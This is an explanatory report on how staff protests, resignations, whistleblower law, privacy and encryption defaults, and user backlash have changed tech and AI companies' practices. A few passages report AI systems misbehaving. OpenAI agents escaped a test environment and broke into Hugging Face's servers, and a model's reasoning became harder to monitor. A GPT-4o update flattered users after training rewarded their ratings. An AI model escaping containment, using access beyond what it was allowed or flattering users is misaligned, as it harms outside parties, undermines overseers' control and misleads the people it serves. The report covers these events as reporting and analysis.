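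In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon when it expired in 2019. A few days later it published AI principles that ruled out several uses, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google still finished the contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The protest almost certainly caused the change, because Google had defended the work until employees objected, and no law threatened to stop it. Google also gave up little money at first, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, although some executives had hoped for much more later.

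That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications might have ruled Google out anyway, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence of staff influence.

Other companies carried on with Maven, and Google gradually returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the list of forbidden uses, including the pledge on weapons, from its principles. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead.

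The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. By then, Google was giving up far more opportunities by keeping it than in 2018, some of the original organisers had left, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Contract terms with an outside party might have lasted longer than a pledge on a web page that Google could edit.

Employees protested again in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the terms that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over it. OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans within days, but users were angry too, so the change can't be attributed to staff pressure alone.

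### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. People who refused could lose shares that had already vested, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

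Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares, some of them with his signature. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their shares and released most of them from the promise.

Kokotajlo's refusal and the publicity probably forced this change. The clause threatened the savings of every employee, including those unconcerned about AI risk, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping a power it said it had never used. Legal pressure may have contributed, because US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements became public only in July, after the company backed down.

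On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
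- support open criticism that protects trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. It had also released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises before the letter appeared, so the letter didn't cause this. It later published its policy on raising concerns. The leading developers did not accept the last request. Their reluctance is understandable, because each employee would decide personally when the other channels had failed, and a company can't know in advance whose judgement will be good. But without an exception of this kind, a manager who ignores a warning can also keep the public from hearing it.

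### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon criticised their safety work as too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, not as fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

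*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. Within days Altman said that OpenAI favoured a coordinated slowdown across the industry. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one too and promised to have independent evaluators permanently on site. On 12 September Altman promised evaluators access similar to that of employees.

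Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn thinks coverage of such incidents made people ready to listen. Lambert (2026) also gives the Hugging Face incident much of the credit in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Executives had also taken similar positions earlier. 杨 reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic员工联署呼吁美国“控制AI发展速度”* that Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause. Coxon probably had more effect on when the chief executives spoke than on what they thought, and Altman's promise of access was also a response to a competitor's.

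OpenAI's programme was narrower than Altman had promised. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. So although OpenAI changed its practice, the accord may well have mattered more than one resignation.

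David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI has had less visible effect. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI improves its safeguards by releasing products and fixing the problems that appear. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).

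OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures, and it has not attributed any change to Robinson. A pause in training that autumn began before his essay (see *How far the pressure reaches into frontier model development*). He also asked for a change in culture, which is harder to check than whether evaluators have desks in the building, because no one can disprove a company's claim that its culture has improved.

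Petitions can attract many more people than resignations because signers give up little. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it. A petition that management supports may influence a government, but it puts no pressure on management. Staff could apply pressure by promising to stop a particular kind of work if, say, 300 colleagues made the same promise, so that nobody would have to take the risk alone.

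### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had co-led work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose details or link the decision to METR.

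Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its rules for such an investigation as it went along. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

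Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Both sides agree that the case concerned sensitive information, and Wang doesn't deny opening the email. They disagree about whether the conduct broke the rules at the time, and about OpenAI's motive. Written policies from September and evidence of how OpenAI treated staff elsewhere in the company who did similar things would help to settle this, but neither is public.

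Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. In November, OpenAI kept METR as one of its four assessors. The assessors' access was narrower than Altman had promised, but the dismissals may not explain that, because OpenAI had already published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

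The dismissals could discourage other staff from sharing information with outside evaluators, even if OpenAI was right. Employees who know that a colleague was dismissed for emailing a specific file to an outsider can avoid doing the same, but if they know only that the colleague worked with an outside evaluator, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, which would reduce this fear without requiring the company to admit fault.

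### What whistleblower law protects

Professional norms may help a dismissed researcher find sympathy and another job, but only a law can force the employer to pay compensation or reinstate them. The most relevant US law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

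If a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This burden of proof helps staff a good deal because companies rarely put retaliatory motives in writing.

The protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. A report to METR, a private organisation, is not a report to a federal authority, and neither is a post on X or a magazine essay. The three researchers might have a claim if they had separately reported a qualifying danger inside OpenAI, but they don't describe doing so in their letter.

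Other laws may help in particular cases. California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, federal law has protected staff there who report suspected securities fraud. The federal law could protect an engineer who reported that the company had told investors about a safeguard that didn't exist, but probably not one who thought a lawful training run was reckless. US labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions, but it often doesn't cover protests about what the company builds.

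### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the case for leaving to researchers he had trained and others in the field. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and suspected that others were doing the same. Those who left could go to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

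The strongest objection to resigning is that the company will carry on with less careful people. Suppose a cautious tester would stop ten out of every hundred dangerous releases and the likely replacement would stop four. If the tester leaves, six more go ahead, and work outside the company has to prevent at least as much harm as those six releases cause. People who leave may also speed up the race to develop AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because of concerns about safety, and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

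Staff who stay can learn things that outsiders can't and act on them before a release. Bengio accepts that they have far more information and resources. Korbak, for example, worked on finding out why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which an outsider could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. But access is useful only if managers act on what staff find, and the company can quickly withdraw it. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. They can do excellent work for years without changing any decision about what to train.

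Whether a worried employee should leave depends partly on the job. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses some of its ability to build stronger models but little of its ability to notice danger. When a safety tester leaves, it may lose the person most likely to object. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people who make models more capable than for people who test them, although he addresses it to anyone who puts safety first. Because it is easy to keep finding reasons to wait, a tester who stays could decide in advance what would justify leaving, such as managers overruling a serious warning twice.

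Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that the public won't support restraint while it can't see what happens inside the companies. At an outside evaluator, a former employee can use inside knowledge without depending on the developer for a promotion or shares. But METR still needs the developer's permission for access, and a developer that dislikes its findings can choose another evaluator next time unless a law or contract prevents it.

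## Encryption and privacy defaults

Unlike staff, users see only the product, and few change even the settings they can see. A default setting applies unless the user changes it, so whoever picks it decides how a company treats most people's data.

Gatekeepers such as Google and Apple, whose browsers and phones connect other businesses to their customers, have changed some encryption and privacy defaults. Ordinary customers and users have changed others by complaining or threatening to leave.

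### Why defaults matter more than options

Security experts had recommended two-factor authentication for a decade, but only 2.3% of active Twitter accounts used it in the second half of 2020, SecurityWeek reported. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, reports that 0.7% of Firefox users opted in when the browser invited them to share usage statistics. Chrome collected similar statistics unless users opted out, and a much larger share took part.

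Google turned on two-step login by default for more than 150 million people. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports a 50% drop in compromised accounts as a result. Google started with accounts that already had backup contact details, so the effect may differ for other users. But at Twitter's opt-in rate, a company would need about 6.5 billion accounts for 150 million people to turn the feature on themselves.

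Users of different products may differ in more than their default settings, so an experiment gives cleaner evidence of the effect of defaults. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) found that preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that participants would refuse cookies. For example, if 30% of people would have refused without the preselection, about 46% would refuse with it.

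People keep defaults because changing them takes effort, because they don't know the setting exists, or because they assume the company picked a sensible one. Marketers and privacy advocates have argued for decades over whether companies should ask before using people's data, and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) attributes that dispute to the power of the default. In April 2023, weeks after Italy's privacy regulator had blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI gave consumers a switch to keep their conversations out of training, but it left training on by default.

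Low take-up also gives a company an excuse to withdraw a protection. Instagram let people in some areas turn on end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender and recipient to read a message, one chat at a time. Meta, which owns Instagram, ended the option in May 2026 because "very few people" used it, according to Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, replies that few people would opt in under those conditions, whether or not they wanted encryption. That is right, though it doesn't show that demand was high. EFF, the civil-liberties group, notes that Meta had publicly promised to make encryption the default on Instagram. If Meta had done so, it could not have cited low take-up as a reason for removing encryption.

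Protective defaults also have a drawback. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) cites research in which people shown preset privacy choices understood them less well than people who chose each setting themselves.

### How the web became encrypted

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. Over plain HTTP, anyone on the network between the two, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can read a page or insert malicious code into it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of pages opened in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from roughly 30% to 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% by about 2020.

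A website needs a certificate to offer HTTPS. The certificate lets browsers check that they have reached the real site. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate, and that administrators often needed over an hour to install it. That December, a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away. Its software obtains and renews them automatically.

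Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services. Squarespace, for example, could switch on HTTPS for all the small businesses whose sites it hosts, most of which had probably never thought about certificates. This made HTTPS the default for site owners as well as for their visitors.

Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 websites that stayed popular from 2015 to 2019. The share without encryption fell from 44% to 14%, and by 2019, 21% used Let's Encrypt. But the largest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere, and Let's Encrypt secured under 4% of connections from Firefox's test version. Let's Encrypt's free certificates therefore explain much of the spread of encryption among small sites, but less of the rise in encrypted page views, which depends heavily on a few huge sites.

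In August 2014 Google also began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results. The change affected fewer than 1% of searches, according to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014). Such a small bonus probably did little by itself, although Google warned that it might increase the bonus.

Chrome's warnings were harder to ignore. In September 2016, Google announced that the browser would eventually label every HTTP page "not secure". Chrome began in 2017 with pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and extended the label to all HTTP pages in July 2018. The table combines figures from Google (2018) and Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

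| Date | Encrypted Chrome traffic on Android | Encrypted Chrome traffic on ChromeOS | Top 100 sites using HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016, label announced | 42% | 67% | 37 |
| February 2018, date set | Over 68% | Over 78% | 81 |
| July 2018, label on all HTTP pages | 76% | 85% | 83 |

Most of the increase came before the full label appeared. Site owners had nearly two years' notice and may have adopted encryption early to avoid the label. But encryption was already spreading before the announcement, partly because revelations of mass surveillance had alarmed large companies. The White House budget office had also ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on their websites, though those sites made up only a small part of the web.

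The "not secure" label and the free certificates probably worked better together than either would have alone. Suppose a small online shop makes $10,000 a year in profit, and the label would drive away 1% of its customers. The owner would lose $100 a year, which is too little to justify buying a $178 certificate but enough to justify installing a free one.

The shift to encrypted web connections has largely stalled since about 2020. From 2022, Chrome users could opt in to a warning that appeared before the browser opened an unencrypted page, and in October 2026 Google turned it on for everyone. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that users overlook the "not secure" label, which appears only after the browser has exposed their data. Before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Thompson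 and colleagues write that many of them could have switched fairly easily but had never given it attention.

In December 2026, Google announced another deadline in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on a type of issuer key called ECDSA P-256. Website owners have 102 days to replace these certificates. If they don't, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning instead of the site.

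### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, tracking was on unless the user turned it off in settings. Apple controls the advertising identifier that lets different companies recognise the same phone, and now withholds it from an app unless the user agrees.

Consent rates were 11% to 15% soon after the launch, and one industry estimate for early 2026 was 38%, according to PPC Land (2026). These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but both suggest that most people refuse when an app has to ask. Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

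A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, described by PPC Land, compared Apple's App Store with Google's and found that the rule raised the chance of an app having an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about one app in 1,400. Critics had warned that apps would start charging users to replace lost advertising income. The rule didn't end tracking. Kollnig and colleagues (2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change and found about as much tracking software in the new versions. A few apps had begun creating substitute identifiers on their own servers.

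The rule benefited Apple as well as its users. Apple sells advertising in its App Store, and it doesn't have to show the tracking prompt for these ads because they use data from its own services. It also often takes a commission when users pay for an app, but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that the prompt for other companies steered users towards refusing, while the one for Apple's own personalised advertising steered them towards agreeing.

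France fined Apple €150 million over the rule in 2025, and Italy fined it about €99 million. In August 2026 Apple settled the German case by promising to redesign the prompt, removing its warning hand symbol and the word "tracking". ZAW (2026), which represents the German advertising industry, said the German authority had confirmed the core of its complaint. But the authority closed the case without finding an infringement, and Apple rejects the authority's assessment. App developers are also seeking £2 billion from Apple in a London court. Apple says it follows the same rules as everyone else (Holt, *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules*, 2026).

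The protection has some value despite Apple's commercial interest, and Germany's data protection authorities welcomed it. But a gatekeeper is less likely to set a protective default that would cut its own income, and other companies have good reason to check whether it follows its own rules.

### A signal that websites could ignore

In 2011, ten years before Apple's prompt, Firefox added a "Do Not Track" setting that let people ask websites not to track them, and the other big browsers followed. The browser sent this preference as an extra line with each page request, and websites were free to ignore it. Honouring the signal meant giving up advertising income, and sites lost nothing by ignoring it because visitors couldn't tell the difference.

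In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the "Do Not Track" signal by default. Advertisers objected that they couldn't infer what a user wanted from a setting Microsoft had chosen, and the main US advertising alliance said its members didn't have to honour it. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. The web's main standards body, W3C, closed its working group on the signal in 2019, after years of dispute over what "tracking" meant.

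A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically similar but has legal force in several US states. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. But Colorado's rules, quoted in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026), bar browsers that come pre-installed on a device from sending such a signal by default.

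Website owners who try to keep their pages out of AI training now face an objection advertisers once raised, that a default setting doesn't show what the user chose. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that software vendors' defaults account for 15% to 78% of these opt-outs, depending on how they are counted, and that few owners choose for themselves. Whether a vendor's default legally counts as the owner's decision is still unsettled.

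### Zoom under pressure from schools, users and regulators

Zoom's daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Strangers broke into lessons and shouted abuse. On 31 March the news site The Intercept reported that Zoom could decrypt calls it had advertised as end-to-end encrypted.

The next day Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive, stopped work on new features for 90 days so engineers could focus on security and privacy. Within the week Zoom made passwords and waiting rooms the default for free accounts and many schools, which kept out most intruders. It later strengthened its encryption and hired outside security experts. It also promised to report within the 90 days on government requests for data, but didn't publish the report until December.

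The timing only partly supports popular accounts that give institutional customers much of the credit. SpaceX banned Zoom before Yuan announced the plan, but New York City's schools and Taiwan's government banned it several days after. The later bans can't explain why Zoom made the plan, though they gave it a strong reason to carry it out. New York's schools resumed using Zoom in May, after it made changes for them. Customers could easily move to Microsoft or Google, and a school could see for itself whether strangers were still getting into its meetings.

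Users won a separate concession in June. Yuan first said that only paying customers would get true end-to-end encryption, because Zoom wanted to help the police with abuse on free accounts. After two weeks of protest, the company agreed to offer it to free users who verified a phone number. This took relatively little extra work, since Zoom was already building the feature for paying customers. When the feature arrived in October, users had to turn it on and lost some functions by doing so, which probably limited how many people it protected.

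Regulators were involved throughout. New York's attorney general wrote to Zoom on 30 March, two days before the plan, and reached an agreement with the company in May. In November, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement over its charge that Zoom had misled users about encryption since at least 2016. The settlement required Zoom to run a security programme and pay for outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Customer pressure may have led to the first repairs, but the settlement better explains why Zoom would keep up the work after customers stopped paying attention.

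### WhatsApp's terms and Microsoft's Recall

In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept new terms by 8 February or lose access to the app. The changes mostly concerned messages to businesses, and private chats stayed encrypted, but many people believed that WhatsApp's owner, Facebook, would read their private chats. People installed Signal, a rival app, about 17.8 million times in one week, up from 285,000 the week before.

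WhatsApp postponed the deadline for accepting its new terms to 15 May, spent the time explaining them, and then went ahead. Signal's new installations amounted to less than 1% of WhatsApp's two billion users, and many people who installed Signal kept WhatsApp too because their friends and family were still on it. WhatsApp did drop its threat to restrict the accounts of people who never accepted the terms. But by then India's government had demanded that it withdraw them and a German regulator had issued an order against Facebook, so the change can't be credited to users alone.

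Microsoft conceded more fully over Recall, a Windows feature it announced in May 2024. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that people can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to have it on by default when people set up certain new computers. Security researchers testing early versions found that malicious software running on someone's account could copy the whole record, including any passwords or private messages shown on the screen.

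On 7 June, less than three weeks after the announcement, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and added encryption that required the user to prove their identity. It then postponed the release, and Recall was still opt-in when it reached the public in April 2025.

Few people could easily abandon Windows over Recall, but the feature had no established users who would miss it, and Microsoft could still sell the computers without it. The company was also trying to repair its reputation after a US government review had blamed it for a serious breach, and its chief executive had told staff in May to put security first. Britain's privacy regulator had asked questions about Recall as well. The researchers' demonstrations best explain the specific changes, since Microsoft fixed the weaknesses they had found.

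### Apple's plan to scan for child abuse images

Backlash can also lead a company to drop a measure meant to protect people. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with codes from child-protection organisations. Apple would learn nothing about a user's matches until there were about 30, and then an employee would check them before reporting the account.

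The threshold of 30 matches made accidental accusations extremely unlikely. Apple assumed the system would wrongly match one innocent photo in a million, so someone with 100,000 photos would expect 0.1 false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is practically zero. That calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from iPhones and made harmless images that produced the same code as unrelated images.

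Supporters had a strong case. Each trade of these images harms the victims again, and Apple was finding very few cases. It made 265 reports to the US clearing house for such material in 2020, while Facebook made more than 20 million. Apple's design would have let it look for known images without having staff or servers inspect everyone's photos.

Opponents worried mainly about what else the system could search for. A government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and users would have no way of knowing. Apple promised to refuse and said it would use only codes that child-protection groups in at least two countries had supplied. But Apple has to obey the law where it sells phones, and it is easier for a government to demand that a company change an existing scanner than build a new one. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan.

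In September 2021, Apple postponed its plan to scan iCloud photos for child sexual abuse material. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data. Apple later adopted its critics' argument, saying that scanning could lead to mass surveillance and create new weaknesses for thieves to exploit.

Which side was right depends largely on whether Apple could have resisted governments' demands to widen the search. The critics' fear was reasonable, but dropping the plan hurt abused children, who had no way to put commercial pressure on Apple. Anthropic's customers likewise objected to a retention rule partly meant to protect outsiders. When users force a company to drop a safety measure, they may be protecting themselves while leaving other people less safe.

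### Which changes lasted

The table compares the main cases. "Cost" means the cost to whoever had to change, and "gatekeeper" means a company that could impose the change on others.

| Case | Could users see the practice? | Could they switch easily? | Cost | Gatekeeper | Threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Yes, after Chrome's label | Yes, to another site | Low once certificates were free | Google, among others | Weak for most sites | Lasted |
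| App Tracking Transparency | Yes, through the prompt | Apps couldn't easily leave the iPhone | High for advertisers, low for Apple | Apple | Mostly against Apple | Lasted, with changes in Germany |
| Do Not Track | No | Hard to know which sites to avoid | High for sites funded by advertising | None that enforced it | Moderate, then faded | Failed |
| Zoom's security | Yes, after intrusions and press reports | Yes | Moderate | None | Strong | Lasted |
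| WhatsApp's terms | Yes, through a notice | No, because contacts stayed | Probably high | None | Moderate | Delayed, then went ahead |
| Recall | Yes, before release | Not from Windows | Low | None | Weak | Became opt-in |
| Apple's photo scanning | Yes, because Apple announced it | Not easily | Low | None | On both sides | Abandoned |

Lasting change usually came when people could see the practice and changing it cost the decision-maker little money. Ease of switching seems to have mattered less. Microsoft and Apple both backed down, at little cost, even though few of their customers were likely to leave. WhatsApp's users could see its new terms just as clearly, but the company went ahead with the change, which supported its plans to earn money from business messaging.

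A gatekeeper mattered most when thousands of companies had to change at once. Zoom could fix its own product, but users could not have persuaded millions of website owners one by one to install certificates. Apple could impose a large loss on advertisers because it didn't bear that loss itself. Several successes involved the threat of law, but so did WhatsApp's case, so the threat didn't guarantee a result. Zoom's 20-year settlement shows that it can make a result last.

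Seven cases are too few to separate these conditions, especially since low cost and lasting change so often appear together. Famous cases are also a selected sample. Suppose users object to 100 new settings and companies give way on 20 of them. If journalists write about 80% of the retreats but only 10% of the refusals, readers will hear of 16 retreats and 8 refusals and conclude that protest works two times in three, when it works one time in five. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by drawing a random sample of changes from an archive of companies' terms and settings, recording which ones users protested against, and checking the defaults again a few years later.

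## User backlash against AI products

Users who dislike a change to ChatGPT can complain online within minutes, cancel their subscriptions and install a rival's app. Between April 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI reversed or amended three decisions within days of such protests. It first withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. Later it brought back a model that users loved for its warmth, although OpenAI thought its replacement was less likely to make people emotionally dependent.

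### How complaints become pressure

A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, so 100,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $24 million a year. Free users bring in far less, but the company hopes to sell them subscriptions or show them advertising. OpenAI can also see a fall in use or a burst of thumbs-down ratings within hours.

Public complaints help managers connect such a fall to a particular decision. Press coverage then spreads the complaints to people who hadn't noticed the decision, including investors and possible recruits.

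Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied 133 boycotts that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, which targeted 177 American and other firms. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Boycotts that no newspaper covered probably did worse. King found that a typical boycott hardly affects sales and that media attention matters more than petition signatures (Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*). His paper *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* reports that companies conceded more often when coverage was heavy, and that boycotts worked better against companies whose sales or reputation had recently fallen.

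Targets' share prices also fell by an average of 0.5% when a boycott began and 0.7% for each day of national coverage. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, a 0.7% fall would be about $10 billion, though an average from the 1990s may not apply to an AI company. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares during the protests described here. Some companies respond to a boycott by publicising their good works. McDonnell and King describe this as a way to defend the firm's image without accepting the activists' claims.

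### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised people too readily, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many users said the flattery made it unusable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

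OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an update made a model more flattering. During part of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

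A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A small trial is also likely to miss rare harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If eager agreement could endanger one in 10,000 of them, 50,000 people would be at risk, but a trial with 20,000 users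 would include about two.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a launch, even when users' ratings were good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, recruit volunteers for some early trials and announce small updates as well as large ones. Outsiders could confirm the rollback by using ChatGPT, but they can't easily check whether the company has since held back a model because of its personality.

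OpenAI says it acted on user feedback and its own monitoring, so complaints deserve part of the credit. Users' considered complaints helped correct a fault that their quick ratings had helped create. A developer will learn little about whether a model is good for people by asking them only whether they liked the last answer.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no notice period. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The next day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could choose it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat).

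The most visible campaigners were a small group. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first nine days and found that they came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, often for work. Many resented losing the choice. The sample leaves out Reddit, where one angry post received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI credited a subset of its paying users for its decision to bring the model back. These users could stop paying, and OpenAI already had the model they wanted.

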